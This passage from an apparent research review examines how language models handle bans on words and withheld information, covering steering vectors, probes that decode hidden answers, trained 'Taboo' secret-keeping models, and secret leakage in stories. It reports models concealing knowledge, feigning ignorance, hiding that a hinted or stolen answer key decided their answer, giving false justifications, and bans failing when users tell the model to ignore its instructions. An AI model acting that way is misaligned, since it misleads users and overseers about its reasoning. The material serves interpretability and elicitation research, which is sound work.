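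This doesn't mean that the written ban itself makes the word more likely. When the ban is in the prompt, later suppressor heads can attend to the forbidden word there and lower its probability. A vector from an earlier layer doesn't capture that later suppression, and if the new prompt doesn't contain the word, those heads have no copy of it to attend to. The requests used to build the vectors were also often unrelated to the word. The word's probability then starts near zero, so a ban can hardly lower it, though a mention can still raise it.

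Just 20 requests per word were enough to make the vectors, but the vectors can damage the text. Stolfo and colleagues saw occasional repetition and nonsense in their steering experiments, and they rejected settings that produced signs of either in validation. They tested word bans on 117 prompts.

Later comparisons of steering methods have focused more on instructions other than word exclusion. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) tests vectors for word inclusion, formatting, language and length, but its tasks don't include word exclusion. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares its method with Stolfo and colleagues' method on formatting instructions.

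### Trained vectors, and bans under attack

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained their vectors instead of averaging activations. They trained each vector to bring a concept into the model's answers when added and keep it out when subtracted. The concepts are broader than single words, for example "terms related to apple trees". They scored answers from 0 to 2 for how well they avoided the concept, followed the rest of the request and stayed fluent.

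In ordinary use, a written ban worked better than subtracting the vector. The order reversed when users told the model to ignore its instructions. That test used 20 stricter rules in place of the broader concepts, so only the scores within each pair of columns are comparable:

| Model | Written ban | Vector | Written ban, under attack | Vector, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
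| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Wu and colleagues point out that models that follow instructions better are also easier to persuade to ignore earlier ones. A user's message can't override a vector this way, because the vector isn't part of the text. Repeating the written ban after the user's message didn't help against this attack, and the scores fell to 0.171 and 0.135.

Candussio and colleagues found a larger gap between written bans and steering in their Taboo experiments. For each forbidden word, they found the sparse-autoencoder feature most active on it. They then steered Gemma 3 4B away from the average of these features' directions, without listing the words in the prompt. About 56% of the clues followed the rules, more than with no intervention but far fewer than with a written ban. A feature can represent a word clearly and still have little effect on whether the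 model says it.

Steering left the clues more useful than a ban in the prompt did. Human players guessed the target from 31.0% of the steered clues and 23.4% of the clues written under the ban. The study had only eight participants, so the difference may not replicate.

### Attention, wording and blocked tokens

Some repairs increase the model's attention to its instructions. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) introduces a method that does this only when the instructions receive less than a target share of attention, and reports better instruction-following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it alongside related methods. These methods may well help when a long conversation has drawn attention away from the rules.

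There is less reason to expect that boosting attention to the instruction would help with a word ban in a short prompt. Adding a constant $b$ to the attention scores of all the instruction's tokens multiplies their weights by $e^b$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The forbidden word and "do not" therefore gain by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same. In Rana's experiments at high pressure, attention to the instruction was slightly higher in failures (28.2%) than in successes (27.2%), so too little attention to it doesn't seem to be the problem there.

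A ban could also name a replacement. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) tried this with Tulu, a language with so little online text that models tend to slip into the related language Kannada. One instruction banned the Kannada word for "I", *naanu*, and required the Tulu word, *yān*. With the full prompt, the rate of Kannada contamination was 5%. It rose to 32% when the researchers deliberately put wrong Tulu grammar in the prompt, so the bans alone didn't account for the low rate. Naming a replacement makes sense if failures come from high pressure, since making an alternative more likely lowers the forbidden word's odds without suppressing that word directly. It doesn't help when the aim is to hide an answer, because the instruction would have to supply a false one.

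Time to reason before answering also helps. gpt-oss-20b did much better at Taboo with reasoning, and its remaining mistakes with the forbidden words were all related forms, such as a noun built from a forbidden verb. Candussio and colleagues found a similar effect in people: 82.1% of players' clues followed the strict rules when given spontaneously, compared with 97.5% when players had time to think.

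The most reliable repair is to block the forbidden tokens during generation. In Taboo, this brought Gemma's compliance to 98.5%, and most of the remaining errors came from saying the target word itself, which the filter didn't block. But the filter blocks tokens regardless of context. One Italian card forbids the phrase *per la miseria*, which contains the common words for "for" and "the". The filter blocked all 2,171 tokens that shared a beginning with a word in the phrase, including parts of unrelated words such as *larghezza* ("width").

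## Whether the withheld answer can still be read inside the network

If a filter blocks the tokens for "California" while Llama-2 completes the bridge sentence, the word still has the highest score just before the filter acts. A ban in the prompt changes the computation that produces the scores. The network might still retrieve the answer and then lower its score, or the ban might keep it from retrieving the answer.

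Researchers who look for a withheld answer in a model's activations might be making one of three claims. The first is that the answer is decodable, meaning that a probe, the logit lens or a similar tool can identify it. The second is that the model computed the answer, in this case by recalling where the bridge is. The third is that the model uses the answer, so removing it from the activations would change what the model writes.

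Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. A tool can decode a word that the model took from its prompt rather than recalled. A model can also use a word without recalling it. Llama-2's suppressor heads, for example, use the word "California" from the instruction.

### When the prompt names the answer

The forbidden fact task is poorly suited to testing whether a withheld answer can still be read inside the network, because a competing prompt contains the answer. Attention heads can carry "California" from the instruction to later positions even if the model has recalled nothing about the bridge. A probe that finds the word at the last position may therefore be detecting only a copy from the instruction.

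Suppression could even make the word decodable, since a linear probe can learn to detect a suppressor head's negative signal as easily as a positive one.

Researchers could partly get around this by forbidding "California" in two different prompts, one about the Golden Gate Bridge and one about the Statue of Liberty. If $R$ is how strongly a tool reads "California" from the last position, then

$$R(\text{bridge}) - R(\text{statue})$$

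leaves out whatever comes from the name alone, since both prompts contain it. A clear difference would mean that the model had connected "California" with the bridge. The attention results of Wang and colleagues hint at such a difference, because the top suppressor heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer than when it is another state.

A cleaner approach is to keep the word out of the prompt, either by describing what is forbidden or by training the secret into the model's weights.

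### Forbidding a concept by describing it

Ramnauth and Scassellati included bans of the descriptive kind in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They wrote prompts for 17 concepts, among them weapons, fraud and self-harm, and gave each prompt in five versions:

| Condition | Added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
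| Forbidden by name | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Forbidden by description | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

The researchers trained a linear probe for each concept and layer to separate sentences about the concept from similar sentences without it. On held-out examples, the probes were right 78% to 83% of the time. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random sentence about the concept above a random one without it, was between 0.86 and 0.92. The researchers then applied the probes to the five versions, excluding replies in which the model broke the ban.

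The main result is an ordering. Concepts are most readable when the prompt asks for them, less readable when it forbids them, and least readable when it leaves them out. The ordering held in three models when the ban only described the concept. These are the average probe scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
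| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

When a ban names the concept, the probes can detect the name itself. In the study's Llama results, when the probes read only the positions of the concept's own words, forbidden and mentioned concepts both score 0.802 at layer 0, compared with 0.219 for absent ones. Layer 0 appears to be the raw embedding, since the study counts 33 layers in a model that has 32, and the raw embedding of "bear" carries no information about the words around it. The gap of 0.583 between forbidden and absent concepts therefore exists before the network has computed anything, and it is almost the same at the last layer (0.588).

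The descriptive bans are meant to remove this problem but only partly do so. In Mistral, the largest difference between a described concept and an absent one, 0.526, also occurs at layer 0. A probe at that layer receives only an average of word embeddings, so it must be responding to words such as "white" and "arctic" rather than to an inference that the description means a polar bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati did train the probes on some near misses, such as a sentence about a large animal in the snow, but this evidently didn't stop them from responding to related words.

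The later layers are more promising. In Gemma the difference peaks at the final layer, and in Llama it averages 0.435 in the early layers, 0.336 in the middle and 0.472 in the late ones. We would expect a late rise if the network inferred the concept from its description. But the researchers trained a separate probe at each layer, so the late probes might be more sensitive. A prompt that used the same descriptive words without forbidding anything would help show how much the ban contributes.

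The ordering also depends on the layer and token position probed. At the last token in layer 3 of Llama, concepts forbidden by name scored 0.667, while mentioned ones scored 0.366, slightly below absent ones at 0.389. In deeper layers, the forbidden concepts became less readable at this position, while the mentioned ones stayed readable. Averaged over all positions, forbidden concepts remained readable almost throughout the network, presumably partly because the average includes the words of the instruction.

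Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational. They don't know whether a readable concept helps the model obey the ban or merely accompanies obedience, and they suggest intervening on the activations to find out.

### Refused answers in prompts that don't ask for them

Some chat models refuse to state the average IQ of a country or the rate of drug abuse in an occupation. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether the refused numbers can be read inside the network when the prompt neither contains nor asks for them.

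One study first used jailbreaks to get three small chat models to give numerical answers they would otherwise refuse to give. It then gave each model the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, politician or invented person, saved the model's internal vector at the last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from that vector. For average national IQ, the correlation between prediction and answer exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For Gemma 2 9B, correlations were around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for a few, while the two smaller models had lower correlations.

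The naming confound can't explain this result, but the probe still may not be reading an answer the model has computed. A vector for "Norway" probably encodes wealth and region, among other things, and a probe could combine these to predict whatever number the model generates when a jailbreak forces it to answer. There are no reliable true values to check these numbers against. The probes also usually predicted better on vectors from the jailbreak prompt itself, which the researchers take as a sign that models may partly make up the answers while responding.

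They also trained probes on the versions of these models without chat training, which don't refuse, and applied them to the chat models. Some of these probes worked about as well as the original ones, particularly for countries, but those for politicians and invented names often worked poorly. So chat training seems to leave much of the information where it was.

To test whether the chat models use the information the probe reads, Shrivastava and Holtzman had them compare up to 15,000 pairs per type, asking, for example, which of two countries has more income inequality, and turned the choices into a ranking. For two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the percentage of women, the rank correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7. They conclude that the models actively use the information. The result fits that conclusion, but the choices could also match the probe's predictions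 because both depend on the same facts about an occupation, even if the models don't use what the probe reads. The models also needed a jailbreak to make the comparisons. A direct test would be to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the choices change.

### Taboo models

Researchers can train a secret into a model so that it needn't appear in any prompt. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built 20 "Taboo" models this way from Gemma 2 9B. Each model gives hints about one secret word, a common noun, but never says it or confirms a correct guess.

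The secret word doesn't occur in the training data. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for more. The Taboo model therefore had to infer its secret word from the hints.

The researchers gave each model ten prompts and applied the logit lens to its replies at layer 32 of 42. They averaged each token's probability over the positions in a reply, removed the tokens the model had written, and took the remaining tokens with the highest averages as guesses. The withheld word's probability often peaked at tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could come next. For their other internal method, they took the sparse-autoencoder features with the highest average activation in the same layer and matched them to words.

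| Method | Secret found in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Trick prompts written by another model | 17.5% |
| Making the reply begin "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess / top five | 35% / 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess / top five | 35% / 55% |

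The logit lens finds words that the models won't say when asked. But five guesses for each of ten replies give up to 50 candidates, and someone who didn't know the secret would have to choose among them. The correct word was the most frequent guess in only 20% of the models.

Guessing from the hints did better than either internal method, which raises a problem like the one with naming. A clue about wedding rings and Olympic victories suggests "gold", so any capable model that processes the clue might represent "gold", even if it has no secret. To rule this out, researchers need to apply the same internal methods to a model without the secret.

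### Three kinds of secret

The follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), includes that control. The researchers trained new Taboo models for "gold", "moon" and "flag", along with two other kinds of model that keep a secret. One kind, also based on Gemma 2 9B, has learned from its training data whether its users are male or female. It tailors its advice accordingly but denies knowing. The other, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction in Base64, a simple text encoding, and follows it without revealing its content.

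A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to name the secret from one exchange with the secret keeper, plus whatever a given method had extracted. It guessed the Taboo word 42.1% of the time from the hints alone and 84.0% of the time when it also had words from the logit lens. Words extracted the same way from the original Gemma model lowered its success to 19.4%, so the useful signal came from the secret keeper and not just from the text of the hints.

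For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers ranked each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation at the chosen positions and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary text on which it is active. With equal activations, a feature active on 1% of text scores 6.6 times as high as one active on 50%. This keeps very common features from crowding out the informative ones.

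A harder test used prompts that demand the secret outright, which the models mostly refuse. In this table, the figures for the encoded instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses, and the others are percentages of correct guesses:

| What the auditor receives | Taboo word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
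| Logit lens words | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| A reply forced to begin with an admission | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The model writing the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

For two of the three secrets, prompting tricks beat every internal method by a wide margin. In the last row, the model has to continue a message in which the user begins to state the secret. The researchers tried this because training teaches the assistant to withhold the secret, and that behavior may not carry over when the model writes as the user.

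Almost no method recovered the secret word from Taboo models that had just refused. Forcing an admission fails there partly because the training strongly suppresses the English word itself, and it worked notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues say the internal methods did poorly because a model can refuse without using the secret word but needs it to give a good hint. If so, whether a secret can be read inside the network depends on whether the current reply requires it.

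An earlier draft of the follow-up reported much better results for the internal methods on Taboo. Its models had trained only on material related to the secret, which left unrealistically strong traces of it in their activations. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The first Taboo models also trained only on the game, so the logit lens's 75% is probably too high.

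### Better readers of the same secrets

The low scores after a refusal were due to the tools as well as the models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. They inserted vectors from the model keeping the secret into the reader model's input and asked the reader what the secret word was. On prompts that demand the secret, the reader named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. Its training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

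*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied a related tool to twelve Taboo models, made from four base models and three secret words, "moon", "ship" and "snow". In this tool, one model describes an activation in a short paragraph and another tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. On prompts that contained none of the three words, the descriptions named a model's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. Models that shared a base had received the same text, so the tool can't have taken the word from the prompt.

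*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) controls for the text in another way. The method groups similar activations and looks for groups that contain vectors from the Taboo model but none from the original model on the same transcripts. It uses only activations from the two formatting tokens at the start of each assistant turn. In 17 of 21 Taboo models, at least one such group had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those models the word ranked first.

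These results strongly suggest that a secret can be decoded even when nobody has named it. The models also use their secrets, since they couldn't give relevant hints otherwise. It is still unclear whether the hints depend on the same signal that the tools read. Researchers could test this by removing the direction for "moon" from the activations and checking whether the model's hints start to describe something else.

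A tool can also detect a secret when the model has no use for it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 Taboo models from Qwen3-8B. Linear probes identified the hidden word with nearly perfect accuracy, even on unrelated requests. But training had changed each model's activations, so a probe can learn to tell the models apart without reading the word. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore treat the result on unrelated requests as a lasting trace of the training, not as evidence that the model is using the word. When they applied the logit lens to the average change in activations from training, the word was easy to find while the model gave hints. It was much harder to find after refusals and unrelated requests, where some readings were close to chance.

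Failing to find a secret doesn't prove that it is absent. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training a reader on one Taboo model's activations made it worse at reporting that model's secret, the opposite of what they expected. For one group of Taboo models, a reader trained on the original Qwen model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on Taboo models with other secrets and 35% for readers trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the readers that failed to report it.

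All these secrets are artificial, and models that acquire a secret in ordinary development may store it differently. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that the knowledge is there. The best ways of eliciting it included fine-tuning the model on honest answers to unrelated questions, showing it examples of truthful answers, and letting it continue plain text without the chat format. Linear probes were good at detecting false answers, but this doesn't reveal the true ones.

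### Telling a model not to think of a word

The instructions discussed so far forbid the model to say something. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether instructions can also change what a model represents while it writes about something else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers told nine Claude models to write out a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote.

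They measured the word's presence with a concept vector. For each word $w$, they recorded the activation $h_w$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about $w$" and subtracted the average over a set $B$ of other words:

$$v_w = h_w - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h_b$$

At each token of the copied sentence, the score is the cosine similarity between $v_w$ and the model's activation. The sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, so a high score can't come from the text the model is writing.

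In every model, the word was more strongly present after "think" than after "don't think". Both instructions name the word, so mentioning it can't explain the gap. Negation alone can't explain it either, because the gap shrank or vanished when the prompt only remarked "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to think about it.

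In the newer models, the word faded to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, while in the older ones it was still present there. Fading this far leaves the word with effectively no influence on the output, so the newer models could represent it without being pushed to say it.

After "don't think", most of the Claude models also represented the forbidden word somewhat more than unrelated words. The difference may be a trace of the forbidden word, or it may again be an effect of naming, since the prompt names that word and not the unrelated ones.

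An independent repeat of the experiment on Gemma 3 27B added the missing baseline, a prompt that asks for the sentence and never mentions the word. "Think" again raised the word's presence, mostly in the second half of the network. "Don't think" raised it only slightly above the baseline, at most a tenth as much as "think" did. The effect was also weaker than in Claude. A tool that describes activations in words separated the conditions much more sharply. A judge scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned it.

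*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that processes images. The model captioned a photo of one thing after being told either to imagine a second thing or not to think about it. In the later layers, its activations matched the second thing more closely after the instruction to imagine it for 95% to 99% of concepts.

The result from Gemma 3 27B seems to conflict with the high probe scores for forbidden concepts in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. Much of the difference probably comes from which token positions each study measured. Averages over all positions include the instruction, which contains the forbidden words or their descriptions, whereas the Gemma measurements cover only the tokens of the reply. In Llama, forbidden concepts fade at the last token, which also fits this explanation.

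We also can't assume that "California" would vanish as completely on the bridge prompt. A model copying a sentence about a sunset has no reason to mention aquariums, so the "don't think" instruction gives it nothing to suppress. On the bridge prompt, the model would say "California" if it weren't forbidden, because it answers the question.

In four of the 2,500 "don't think" trials on Gemma, the sentence to be copied contained the forbidden word. Each time, the model rewrote the sentence to avoid it. When the word was "bread", "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

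## When leaving a word unsaid amounts to concealment

A model conceals a fact when it keeps a reader from learning something it could have told them. Avoiding a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A sentence about warm material in a heated compartment avoids the word "bread", but most readers could guess what is in the oven. A model that is asked which state a bridge is in and answers "California, Oregon or Nevada" uses the forbidden word but still leaves the reader unsure where the bridge is.

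Concealment also depends on the reader, since the answer "Nevada" can mislead a user who can't see the ban but not the person who wrote it. One way to express this is by how far a text moves a particular reader's log-odds:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{log-odds}(\text{fact} \mid \text{text}) - \text{log-odds}(\text{fact})$$

Zero means that the reader has learned nothing about the fact, and a negative value means that the text has misled them.

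### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested how much a secret word leaks into a story. They gave a writer model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser, by default the same model, then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given secret. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

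No story contained its secret word, but the guesser picked the right story up to 79.3% of the time. In a harder test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word:

| Model | Right story, "do not mention or hint" | Right story, "avoid all associations" | Exact word named, "do not mention or hint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
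| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Some of the leaks are obvious. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens, and the guesser named the word on its first attempt.

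A score of 79% in a choice between two stories corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1. If every story gave only that much evidence, a reader choosing among 10,000 equally likely nouns would raise the probability of the right one from 0.01% to about 0.04%. The guessers named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials, so the evidence must vary greatly between stories, and some must almost reveal the word.

Each score comes from 420 comparisons, but those comparisons reuse the same 15 stories, so the scores are less precise than 420 independent comparisons would make them. If the stories had nothing to do with the secrets, chance would typically move a model's score about 8 points from 50%. The top four results are well above chance, but GPT-5.4's 41.9% could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with two other sets of words (41.0% and 32.6%), which makes a real effect more likely.

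Having a secret word in the prompt seems to cause a model to leak it, and telling the model not to reveal the word usually reduces the leak. Holtzman and West's own control suggests this, although they conclude that the instruction forces the leak. Without the instruction, guessers picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. With it, the rate fell by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by 57 points for GPT-5.4. Only Opus leaked equally with and without it.

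### Writing away from the secret

When given the stricter instruction to avoid all associations with the word, most models wrote stories that seemed less related to the secret word than the other story did. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. A guesser looking for a story about patience picks the wrong one, so most scores in that column are far below 50%.

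A reader who knows about the instruction can reverse the guess, which would be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. But warning the guesser to look for conspicuous absences raised accuracy above chance only for Opus (59.5%) and Grok (69.8%). When the guesser had to name the word without any candidates, its successes fell from 45 to 2 out of 210. The stricter instruction therefore conceals the word quite well from a reader with no idea what it might be, but poorly from one who suspects a particular word and knows that the model is avoiding it.

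A set of stories can reveal more than a single story. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whatever the secret was, except when the secret was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who read the whole set could identify that secret from the missing lighthouse.

### Length, decoys and model size

Short jokes didn't leak the secret at all. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the text couldn't depend on the word. Jokes with a long setup leaked for several models, while five-paragraph essays leaked only for Llama. The secret can influence any of a story's many choices of setting, character and imagery. Even a one-word answer, which involves only one choice, can be revealing, as when Llama-2 answers "San Francisco" instead of "California".

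A decoy word can reduce some of the secret word's influence. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second word and not to mention that one either. For Llama, recognition of the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy was recognised 71% of the time. The decoy helped less with DeepSeek and Opus and didn't help with Sonnet. In 75 trials, a guesser named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West infer that a model writes towards one concept or the other. The evidence for this is thin, since we would expect the guesser to name both words in only one or two trials even if the two were independent.

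Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. If the small models also guessed from their own stories, as in the main test, some of this difference may come from poor guessing. The score also depends on which model guesses. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, while DeepSeek matched them 78% of the time.

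Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, found the opposite trend with model size. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's text alone, when it feigns ignorance of a topic. The traces of deception became fainter as models grew, and the classifiers did no better than chance on any model above 70 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A larger model may write richer stories, with more places for a secret to show, and also say "I don't know" more convincingly.

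### Reasoning towards an answer already seen

A model can also conceal how it arrived at an answer. Developers often have questions with good answers but no written reasoning, so they show a model each question and its answer and have it write the reasoning for training. The model may then justify the answer instead of deriving it. A common remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

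Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this remedy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They measured the answer's influence in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the weighted share of the answer's own content words that appear in the reasoning. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the answer. Trajectory anchoring is how much seeing the answer narrows the model's choice of each next word:

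$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t} \Big[ H(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})) - H(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})) \Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer, $R$ is the reasoning, and the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about the next word. If eight words are equally likely without the answer and two are equally likely with it, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1, so that position contributes 2 bits.

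The scores below are scaled against reference texts, with reasoning written without the answer near the low end and the answer itself near the high end:

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer until the end" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| A stronger version with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

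The ban slightly reduces the overlap in words, but it makes the reasoning depend more on the answer, word by word. Peng and colleagues compare this to ironic rebound in people, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. Their experiment is better suited to showing a rebound than most white-bear experiments on language models because it includes the same task without the ban.

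They didn't look for the monitoring process inside the network, however, and there is a simpler explanation. Text that avoids stating an answer may be harder to predict for a model that isn't given the answer, which would widen the entropy gap even if the network has no monitoring process.

Having the model write an outline first works better. It lists abstract steps, such as planning and inference, then writes the reasoning to fit them. Like a decoy word, the outline gives the model something other than the answer to write towards, although the answer stays visible throughout.

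Under both instructions, the reader is supposed to see the answer at the end, but can't easily tell that the writer knew it from the start.

### False claims that go uncorrected

Models can also leave a reader misinformed when the prompt doesn't forbid any words. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests containing false claims, such as that Tesla's Model S launched in 2008, when it in fact reached customers in 2012. Eight models corrected 80% to 99% of the claims when given only the request. The researchers then added details of a routine task, such as a thesis to write, a format and a word limit.

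| Model | Corrected when alone | Of those, accepted within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates overstate how often a model would accept a claim in a single request, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each task and counted a claim as accepted if the model went along with it in any of them. In a separate test of all 300 claims, apparently with one version each, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% and Sonnet 4.0%.

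The prompts also partly asked the models to leave things out, with phrases such as "no disclaimers needed" and "skip the intro", which the researchers identify as the main driver of the effect. Telling GPT-5.1 to state the claim as fact without caveats, within a 50-word limit, raised acceptance to 90.0%. A length limit alone raised DeepSeek's acceptance from 3.3% to 24.7%, which is better evidence of omission that the prompt didn't request.

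Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.5-9B registers the error in a false claim even when it doesn't act on it. They studied 134 claims that the model corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task. The model's internal vectors at the false claim were almost identical in the two conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The claim's words were also about equally improbable to the model in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.96. At the last token, the two conditions separated most clearly in layers 11 to 23.

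The similar vectors are weak evidence for this. In the researchers' examples, phrases such as "without any extra explanations" come after the claim, so they can't change its vectors. The matching surprise shows that the task didn't make the claim more predictable, but a true claim containing a rare number might be equally surprising. Comparing each false claim with a true version would show whether the model detected the error.

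Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Chen and colleagues, who averaged the difference between the last-token vectors in the two conditions and added the result in the middle of the network. Qwen then corrected 58.2% of the claims it had been accepting, compared with 20.5% when they added a written instruction to check facts. This shows that Qwen can still make the correction during the task. But the vector may work partly by making the model ignore the task, since Qwen's score on a general reasoning test fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

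Qwen could leave "2008" uncorrected without an attention head lowering the probability of the correct date. It could start the requested summary and never reach a point where it would state that date.

### Hints that disappear from the answer

Reasoning models write a long text, often called thinking tokens, before the answer that users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 12 open models. Each multiple-choice question included a hint toward a wrong option, attributed to a source such as a professor or a stolen answer key. The models gave the hinted answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. In 0.5%, only the answer mentioned it. The share of cases where only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

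In some of these cases the model had already worked out the right answer. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical, which makes option A correct. It then noted that the answer key listed C and replied only "C". Young found this pattern while reading about 60 cases by hand, so we don't know how common it is. In another case, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported the correct option, but its answer gave a new medical argument for the hinted one.

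The 55.4% figure is weaker evidence of concealment than these examples. Young searched for keywords, including common ones such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". A thinking text of several thousand words may contain one by accident, while a single-letter answer such as "C" can't contain any, because it leaves out all the reasoning and not only the hint.

Some of the prompts also come close to giving an order. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, describes a hint about a stolen answer key that explicitly tells the model to use the information. A model that gives the hinted answer may be resolving a conflict between truth and obedience, much as Llama-2 does when a prompt forbids "California". The user supplied the hint, so the only thing hidden from them is whether it decided the answer.

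A false justification hides more than silence does. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gives an example in which a user who is "usually correct" favours Jupiter as the Red Planet. GPT-5.2 chose Jupiter and cited its Great Red Spot as the reason. It did not say that the user's belief may have influenced it until it was asked.

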